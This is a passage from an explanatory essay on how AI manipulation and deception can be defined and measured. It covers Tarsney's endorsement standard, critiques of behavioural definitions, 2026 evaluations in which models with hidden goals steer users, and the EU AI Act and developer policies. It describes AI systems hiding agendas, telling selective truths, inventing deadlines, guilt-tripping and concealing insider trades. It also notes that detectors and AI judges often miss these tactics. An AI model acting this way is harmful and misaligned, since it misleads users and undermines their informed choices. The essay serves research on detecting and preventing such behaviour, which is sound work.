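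This suggests a test for an AI assistant. The tester gives it information about two filters, one that did well in the laboratory but has poor customer reviews, and another that has good reviews but failed in the laboratory. An assistant that edits for relevance will mention laboratory results for both filters if the customer cares about them. One that mentions only laboratory results for one filter and only reviews for the other is selecting facts by which way they push the customer. The tester doesn't need to know what the assistant intends or believes. *JANUS*, a 2026 evaluation built on a related idea, covers language models that mislead using only facts, which psychologists call "paltering" when people do it.

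A barrister, a job applicant and someone giving a eulogy all choose facts that support a particular conclusion, but their audiences expect this and can allow for it, so choosing facts this way isn't enough for manipulation. A reasonable rule might be that selection is manipulative when the speaker chooses facts because they support a particular conclusion, and relies on the audience to take them as a fair account. The news channel and the filter store meet both conditions, but the nutrition label doesn't meet the first and the barrister doesn't meet the second.

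Advertising is a somewhat difficult case for the rule. Most customers know that stores pick their best results, but a customer can't correct for this properly unless she knows roughly how many results there were to pick from. If she thinks that one, three and twenty tests are equally likely, a single reported success should bring her credence to about 0.54. That is right for a store that ran three tests but too high for one that ran twenty. The store that ran twenty is relying on her to underestimate how selective it was, even though she knows that it selects.

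The rule also does not cover the frightened traveller, who may know why the speaker chose those crashes. The stories influence the traveller through their vividness, so if this is manipulation, a definition based on bias would have to cover it.

Selective disclosure is also hard to classify when it serves a good cause. Tarsney imagines an AI system that conceals evidence about vaccine side effects so that people will believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. This is manipulation under the rule, because the system chooses facts that favor one conclusion and relies on people to take them as a fair account. It might not be manipulation under *RCMN*'s measure, because the evidence warrants the resulting belief. Tarsney agrees with the rule's verdict here because he doesn't want AI systems to decide what people ought to believe.

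## What a person would endorse with full information

Under Tarsney's own definitions, a statement is manipulative if it tends to move the target's choice further from the one she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and deceptive if it tends to do the same to her beliefs. This is probably the closest anyone has come to joining the two approaches, because researchers could in principle measure it and the standard still comes from the target's own reflection.

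Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if she has seen all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. "Available" means open to humanity in general, like records on the public internet. She may still reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Tarsney chose these modest conditions so that researchers can put real people in them, or close to them, and see what they decide. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of a person would do, so a definition that relied on one would require someone else to decide for her.

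Tarsney sets three requirements for a definition. First, it has to cover true statements that mislead, so a ban on falsehoods isn't enough. In 2021 Owain Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", and that users could ask a system whether a day's research would change their minds. Tarsney likes the idea but points out that people can't question an advert, and that they might trust a capable system so much that they never think to ask. Second, the definition has to work without attributing mental states to the AI, since a system that can sell people a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Third, the standard has to be the target's own. If it were what is actually good for people, a system could exaggerate the benefits of exercise to anyone it thought lazy.

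The word "endorse" matters too, because the test is what a fully informed person would approve of for her actual self, rather than what she would want for her informed self. Suppose a customer wants to read some reviews before she buys a coat. A fully informed version of her wouldn't bother, having read them all, but would still think it sensible for her actual self to read them. The philosopher Peter Railton had taken a similar approach to well-being. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains why with the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned to love difficult mathematics. That self's desire to do mathematics all day has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer.

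### How to measure it

Suppose a customer thinks a coat has a 50% chance of lasting five winters, but would say 30% under semi-ideal conditions. Her belief starts 20 percentage points away from the one she would endorse.

| Her belief after the message | Distance from 30% | Is the message deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 points | Yes |
| 40% | 10 points | No |
| 5% | 25 points | Yes, because it overshoots |

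Choices have no built-in measure of distance between them, so Tarsney uses a ranking. A message is manipulative if it tends to make a person switch to an option that, from the semi-ideal standpoint, she would rank below the one she would otherwise have picked.

Tarsney would test a whole system by comparing what people choose at the start, what they choose after the AI's message, and what they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. For example, an assistant that sells washing machine warranties could be tested with three groups of 100 similar customers. In the first group, 40 people buy the warranty without hearing from the assistant. In the second, 70 buy it after talking to the assistant. The third group spends an afternoon studying the terms, repair records and reviews, and 25 conclude that buying is the right choice. The assistant raised sales by 30 percentage points, whereas full information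 would have lowered them by 15.

But group totals can hide manipulation. If 40 people had bought the warranty in every group, the assistant might still have talked 20 people into a warranty they didn't need and 20 others out of one they did need. To find out, the tester would have to question the same people before and after the assistant's message, and by the second round of questions the message might affect how they read the repair records.

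Tarsney admits that such testing is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". If 20 people spent two hours on each of 200 questions, testing one model would take 8,000 hours, and companies can easily produce new variants of a model. He suggests training other AI systems on the results of sustained human inquiry, then using them to spot misleading statements and add the missing context. This would take much less human time, but the verdict would then rest on a model's prediction of what people would endorse.

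### Weak will, bad luck and stubbornness

The definition handles misleading truths well, including the case of the traveller frightened by reports of real plane crashes, which the rule about selective disclosure did not cover. The reports were manipulative if he would endorse flying after reading the safety figures and calming down. Nagging parents into buying a phone is also manipulative if, on reflection, they would have refused. Tarsney says manipulation need not be covert, since adverts and political messages can work on people who recognise them as such.

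Whether paternalistic influence is manipulative depends on what the target would endorse with full information. Suppose a coaching app tells two men that exercise will cure their back pain within a week, when the evidence indicates that it takes months. Even with full information, one of them would rather spend his evenings playing chess. If the app gets him to the gym, it has manipulated him. The other has meant to get fit for years and keeps putting it off. The same exaggeration moves him towards the choice he would endorse, so it isn't manipulative. It can still count as deceptive under Tarsney's separate definition of deception, if it leaves him with a less accurate idea of how long exercise takes to work.

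But the app could have shamed the second man every evening until he went, without misleading him about anything. Neither definition covers that. Tarsney seems willing to accept this kind of result. He replies to Kenton and colleagues that their criterion of bypassed deliberation concerns the process, whereas he cares about the outcome. He says that someone who simply believes a trustworthy adviser also skips deliberation, and that heuristics can lead people to wise choices. By the same reasoning, the health assistant that told stories about false alarms until the man said 9% didn't deceive him. Anyone who thinks that manipulation wrongs people even when it leads to an outcome they want will find this hard to accept.

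An honest statement can also count as deceptive under this definition. Suppose that man had known how rare the disease was and started with an estimate of 1%. The assistant truthfully tells him that his test was positive, says nothing else, and he jumps to 90%. If he would settle on 9% under semi-ideal conditions, the statement has moved him from 8 points away to 81 points away. It counts as deceptive if most patients would react as he did. This is useful guidance for developers, because the assistant ought to have explained the result, but it seems unfair to accuse the assistant of deception. The problem is smaller if we judge whole conversations, which Tarsney allows by letting a "statement" be of any length. An assistant that goes straight on to explain the base rate would then not count as deceptive.

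Stubborn people cause more trouble for Tarsney's definition. Suppose Mia, the party member who won't believe that her leader is a murderer, would still deny it after reading the whole court file and thinking about it for a month. If an honest summary of the evidence convinced her for one evening, the summary would count as deceptive, because it moved her away from the belief she would endorse. A lie about bribed witnesses would not count as deceptive if it restored her faith in him. Tarsney could avoid this by requiring that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, but then somebody would have to decide what counts as reasoning well, which he designed the definition to avoid.

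### How much information is all of it

The false midnight deadline is a difficult case because semi-ideal conditions include only public information, and a store's pricing plans are private. A customer who had read the entire internet might still not know whether the price was going up, and might reasonably endorse hurrying. Read literally, the definition could therefore miss one of the clearest examples of manipulation. The obvious fix is to add the information available to the AI system and the company behind it, which an auditor could often obtain.

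There is also too much public information about washing machines for anyone to read it all, so a tester has to prepare a summary. Whoever decides what goes into it has the same opportunities to steer people as the assistant does.

Some relevant information isn't in any record. Shemmer points out that facts about two films may not be enough to choose between them, because you also need to know how they would affect you. Philosophers could respond by requiring the informed self to have experienced every life open to her. David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected that this is incoherent, because she would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once. Tarsney avoids the objection by requiring only records and time, but records may leave out much of what someone needs to know when deciding whether to have a child.

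### When fair presentations disagree

People who see the same information in a different order can reach different conclusions. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral dilemmas in varying orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

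Extra time to reflect doesn't necessarily make people's judgments steadier. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects of order and framing were no smaller. This is awkward for Tarsney, because time to reflect is one of the two things semi-ideal conditions provide. However, people's views about warranties may be steadier than their views about moral puzzles, which experimenters choose because they are difficult.

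Suppose a patient with a bad knee is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy, and a hospital has two booklets that contain the same facts and both seem fair. She would choose physiotherapy after reading the one that begins with the risks of surgery, but surgery after reading the one that begins with its success rate. An AI system that talks her into surgery has manipulated her if we judge by what she would choose after reading the first booklet, but not if we judge by the second.

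A tester could call an influence manipulative only if every fair presentation would lead the person to a different choice. That would avoid false alarms, but it would give persuaders the most freedom with the people who are easiest to sway. Anything that got this patient to choose surgery would pass. The tester could instead report a proportion, for example that seven out of ten fair presentations lead her to physiotherapy. This seems better to me than forcing a yes or no, though somebody still has to decide which presentations are fair.

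Order may not be the only source of the disagreement. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that idealizing one person can produce several ideal selves who want different things. Horne's example is Greenie, who cares intensely about the environment. With full information she might become a conservationist or an eco-terrorist, and each of these selves would appall the other. Horne answers that the actual Greenie is free to choose which ideal self to listen to. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, similarly concludes that people can't forever try to approximate an idealized self and have to create themselves. This may be good advice for Greenie, but it doesn't help a tester much, because if a chatbot has spent a year making eco-terrorism attractive to her, her choice of ideal self is part of what the tester needs to assess.

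Shemmer describes a related case in which a man's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the actual man to convert too, even if he learned that his informed self wanted him to. Yet if his informed self would endorse the conversion, a chatbot that wore him down until he converted would pass Tarsney's test.

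### Whether misleading is enough for deception

Most of the later criticism concerns the decision to leave out the AI's mental states. Thormann (2026) argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that behavioural definitions like Tarsney's can't reliably separate deception from error. In one example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. John knows it is Monday, but he changes his mind when she shows him the phone. Her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, although she believed it herself. Thormann's AI example is a language model that has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, tells a user so, and links to a forum as proof.

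Thormann concedes that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not deception, which greatly weakens the example. We can call calm water deceptive without accusing it of deception. Judith Simon also drops intent in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), and she admits that this blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake. She compares her approach to discrimination law, which can condemn a practice for its effects on a group regardless of intent. Another option is to require that the system benefit, as *AI Deception* (2025) does when it describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that are good for them. The seahorse answer would then not count as deception unless the system gained from the user's mistake.

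Thormann proposes a separate definition of strategic deception. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to believe a false claim, internally represents that claim as false, and acts because of internal states that function to produce the belief. These states can be much simpler than human beliefs and desires, and even a thermostat has very simple ones about temperature. Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system can be dangerous whatever is going on inside it, but argues that a strategic deceiver is more dangerous because it can adapt to each listener.

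That is plausible, but adapting to listeners may not require any view about what is true. A sales bot could learn which sentence sells best to which customer by tracking only purchases. It might then mislead thousands of people without meeting Thormann's definition, though it would meet Tarsney's, which considers the effect on those people.

A developer who wants to fix a misleading system needs to know why it misleads. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but no part of the program selects concealment for its misleading effect. Shkolnikov thinks behavioural definitions can help classify risks but are too coarse to explain what causes the behaviour. Better training data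 might correct a model that believes a seahorse emoji exists, but it would do little for a model that knows the truth and hides it.

Finding that cause is difficult, though. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that strategic deception is hard to discuss without referring to mental states, but that models' beliefs are unstable and depend heavily on context. It therefore allows that avoiding talk of mental states might be more fruitful, even if the result wouldn't strictly be a deception detector.

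How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged statement. Tarsney's main remedy is to add context, and the user who asked about the seahorse emoji needs a correction whether or not the model was being strategic. He also suggests that regulators could ban models that are especially prone or willing to mislead. Regulators could tell from the measurements alone that a model is prone to mislead, but they would need evidence about the model itself to show that it is willing to.

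## How current tests and rules define manipulation

Tarsney's method is too slow for a developer who has to test a model before releasing it. The tests published in 2026 use quicker substitutes, such as counting suspicious tactics in a model's messages, giving the model a hidden goal, or measuring how much people's beliefs change. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies only if the influence causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, a condition that these tests mostly leave out.

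### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately circumventing or degrading their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The definition covers both bypassing and subverting reason. Neither is directly observable in a conversation, so the researchers used two proxies. The process measure was how often the model used any of eight "manipulative cues", such as appeals to guilt. The outcome measure was whether people changed their beliefs or acted as the model encouraged them to.

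The study consisted of nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. Everyone gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after one of three experiences.

- Explicit steering: they talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues.
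- Hidden goal only: they talked to the same model with a hidden goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
- Cards: they read one-sided arguments on flip cards and talked to no chatbot.

Afterwards, the researchers gave participants a chance to act on their new opinion, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment. The results below come from the study's published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards.

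| Outcome | Explicit steering | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot did much better than the cards in finance and somewhat better in public policy. In health, the chatbot with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards, and participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful than the others. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. A developer who tested in only one country and one domain would therefore learn little about the others.

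These figures don't show how much of the change was due to manipulation, because no group talked to a chatbot that argued openly and honestly for the same side. The cards only allow a comparison between chatting and reading. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people in the finance experiment may simply have engaged more deeply with the technical details when they could discuss them. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of legitimate persuasion. The measure is also rather coarse, since it counts a move from 49 to 51 as a change of sides but not a move from 90 to 52.

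### Whether counting cues predicts changed minds

In the public policy conversations, an AI judge found at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions of the chatbot changed about the same number of minds and won about the same number of signatures, with no statistically significant difference in either.

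Explicit steering did have a significantly larger effect on some beliefs about finance and health. Akbulut and colleagues had checked the judge's accuracy only on public policy, so they didn't count cues in the finance and health conversations. It is therefore unclear whether cues caused the larger effect.

Results varied by cue. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The model may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires.

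A low cue count is therefore poor evidence that a model has little influence. The count could still be a good measure of attempted manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues think is harmful even when it fails. But that depends on how well the cues identify manipulation, and some cues are defined better than others.

An appeal to fear counts as manipulation only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate photograph of a diseased lung would not count. An appeal to guilt counts whenever it makes people feel that they have acted badly, whether or not they have. Telling a drunk driver that he could have killed someone would therefore count. Casting doubt on a person's environment includes questioning what the news media tell them, so a fact-checker's correction of a newspaper error would count too.

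The list also has no cue for selective truth, which is a large gap. It would miss the caveats that chatbots attached to rival books in the 2026 book-buying experiment.

People also disagree about what counts as a cue. On clear examples labelled by experts, the AI judge was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of responses, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. Experts also labelled a small sample of the harder set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.15 with the AI judge and −0.05 with lay raters. The researchers chose these cases for their difficulty, so agreement on ordinary conversations should be better, but people need help mainly with the hard cases.

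### Labels based on a hidden goal

*The Hidden Puppet Master* reports a similar gap between tactics and effects. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden incentive and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The incentive could be harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or good for the user. The study therefore labels a chatbot manipulative based on its instructions, even when the influence is well meant.

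The researchers then scored all the conversations with four earlier methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs had moved (coefficients ranged from about −0.05 to 0.04). The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of 0.137 but isn't designed to distinguish manipulation from good arguments.

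AI models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating. The changes they predicted correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46, but were off by about 15 points on average. The conversations may contain information that the tactic detectors miss. But the models were also given each person's starting rating, which helps with prediction by itself, since someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to rise.

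### Fifteen tactics and a simulated user

*CogManip*, by Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict these results. They define manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses a person's deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. They gave 13 models a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, then ran each through 1,000 short conversations. An AI judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, including false urgency, flattery and emotional blackmail, and rated how well the user had resisted. Higher total tactic scores went with much lower resistance (correlation −0.89).

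This is weak evidence about people, because the user was another language model, instructed to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the AI targeted one of its weaknesses. The same judge scored the tactics and the resistance in a single pass, so a conversation that seemed manipulative could easily have received a bad score for both. The correlation also uses averages over 200 conversations, which hide most of the variation between individual conversations.

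Unusually, the judge read the private notes each model wrote before replying, as well as the reply itself. This partly tests intent, but the instructions made the judge very quick to find manipulation. They told it not to give a zero lightly and said that a single extra sympathetic sentence could count, so a doctor who plans to break bad news gently might score a point or two.

Yue and colleagues also had people score 1,680 of the conversations. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120 out of 150, while the AI judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. After adjusting for each annotator's scoring habits, the researchers found a correlation of 0.459 between human and AI scores, which they regard as support for the judge's reliability. The correlation shows that the judge and the annotators were responding to some of the same things, but they could still disagree a lot about any one conversation.

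### A different measure for each task

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) define manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. They make no claims about what models intend. They tested six models in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks and ranked the models by manipulativeness on each of the first five. The average correlation between two rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank on one task barely predicted its rank on another.

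Part of the explanation may be that the tasks measured different things.

- In a sales task, the measure was the share of a buyer's questions that the model answered misleadingly or falsely.
- In a bargaining task, a model manipulated if it overstated how much it valued something by more than 10%.
- In a village that shared a common fund, the measure was how much a model kept for itself.
- In a hiring committee, it was how far a model favoured its own candidate in a private rating, before any discussion.

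The sales and bargaining measures fit the definition reasonably well. The common-fund and private-rating measures fit less well, because keeping money back is selfish but need not mislead anyone, and a private rating hasn't influenced anyone yet. The low correlation is still a good reason not to summarise a model with one manipulation score, though it doesn't show that models lack a general tendency to manipulate.

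The sales results also support the idea that indifference to reasons shows only when an honest argument would lose the sale. Product quality affected the models' honesty over three times as much as instructions that forbade or permitted manipulation. A tester who gave the models only good products to sell would have found little dishonesty.

Each of these tests can raise a false alarm and miss a real case.

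| Test | What earns the label | A false alarm | A missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, process | Any of eight cues | Making a drunk driver feel guilty | Adding caveats only to rival books |
| Akbulut and colleagues, outcome | A belief or action moves towards the model's goal | A good argument that succeeds | A guilt trip that fails |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | A hidden incentive | Sound advice from an assistant that secretly wants users to sleep more | Openly begging a user to stay online |
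| Yue and colleagues | Any of 15 tactics, read alongside the model's private notes | A planned sentence of sympathy | Guilt-tripping that the model never planned |
| Zaman and colleagues, sales task | Misleading or false answers | An honest error about the product | A true answer that plays on the buyer's guilt |

### The European Union's prohibition

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Article 5 sets several conditions, and the ban covers only systems that meet all of them.

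Paragraph 1(a) first requires a technique that is subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive. The European Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes the wider wording to European Parliament amendments. Without those amendments, the ban would have covered messages flashed too quickly to notice but not false deadlines.

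"Purposefully" suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation, but lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's guidance requires intent. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) takes it to require that the provider or deployer intend significant harm, and infers that manipulation for the user's benefit may be allowed. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads it as requiring no human intent to deceive, as long as the system uses the techniques. The second reading fits the article better, because the article covers systems with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. A sales bot that learned to use false deadlines by trial and error could therefore meet this condition.

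The technique must also materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is the part of the law closest to the philosophers' idea of subverting reason, but it is narrower. It doesn't cover a chatbot that changes someone's opinion without affecting any decision. It probably doesn't cover nagging either, because parents who buy a phone after ninety requests may know everything relevant about the phone.

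Lastly, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, this harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe and reversible it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are.

Paragraph 1(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not separately mention informed decisions. Wiggin, another law firm, gives the example of an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with predatory financial products. The list does not include ordinary biases, so paragraph 1(b) would not normally apply to a store that adds a warranty to every order and relies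 on customers' inertia, a weakness nearly everybody has.

### Lawful persuasion and the harm threshold

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They exclude "lawful persuasion" from the prohibited practices. DLA Piper summarises lawful persuasion as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotion while explaining the system's objectives and how it works.

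Allowing emotional appeals avoids the false alarms that come from treating every non-rational influence as manipulation. Because the exclusion emphasizes explanation, it partly tests whether influence is hidden, but some influence works just as well in the open. For example, a chatbot could explain that its owner earns more when users stay online, then beg a lonely user not to leave. Privacy World adds that lawful persuasion must also respect individual autonomy. This requirement might rule out the chatbot's plea, but regulators would have to decide what respecting autonomy requires.

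The guidelines also exclude from the ban "manipulative, deceptive and exploitative AI systems that are not likely to cause significant harm". The Commission evidently accepts that a system can be manipulative and still be allowed. The table applies the conditions of paragraph 1(a) to some earlier cases and adds one that the ban should cover.

| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Impairs an informed decision | Significant harm likely | Banned |
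|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false deadline sells a coat | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A chatbot secretly steers readers to sponsored books | Probably | Probably | No | No |
| Guilt moves a saver between identical funds | Probably | Doubtful, as she knows the terms | No | No |
| A coach exaggerates a smoker's risk and he quits | Yes | Yes | No, he is better off | No |
| False claims persuade a pensioner to risk all her savings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

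The threshold makes sense if the aim is to ban only the worst systems. Other laws can deal with the rest, and EU consumer law already lets courts stop a false deadline without proof of loss. But the threshold makes the ban a poor definition of manipulation, because the first four cases fall outside it for reasons mostly unrelated to how the system influenced anyone.

Small losses spread over many people are harder to classify. If a false deadline costs each of a million customers £5, nobody suffers much, but the total is £5 million. Regulators should consider the number of people affected, among other factors, so they might treat this as significant harm to a group. Akbulut and colleagues measured effects below the EU's threshold, partly because slight harm to individuals could add up to large harm to society.

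The EU amended Article 5 in 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, they concern child sexual abuse material and sexual and intimate content made without consent. They therefore don't extend Article 5's ban on manipulation to less harmful cases.

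### Developers' own definitions

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. The constitution sets no harm threshold for manipulation. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

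This covers the saver, whose guilt had no basis, even though she lost nothing. The rule about emotion also covers open guilt-tripping, which the rule of thumb might miss. The rule of thumb also relies on the model to detect its own manipulation. A model that has learned to flatter people because they rate flattery highly may not identify it as anything to be uncomfortable about.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more weight on the system's aims. The 2025 versions forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and they count concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. That rule would cover an assistant that mentioned only a water filter's one good test result to make a sale. It applies less naturally to the companion chatbot that learned guilt-tripping from novels, which has no obvious agenda.

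Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead aims to identify models that could do severe damage. Since September 2025 it has included a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to harm on a severe scale. The company reported early results from the Gemini 3 Pro experiments under this framework. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so a weak model could repeatedly invent deadlines without reaching it.
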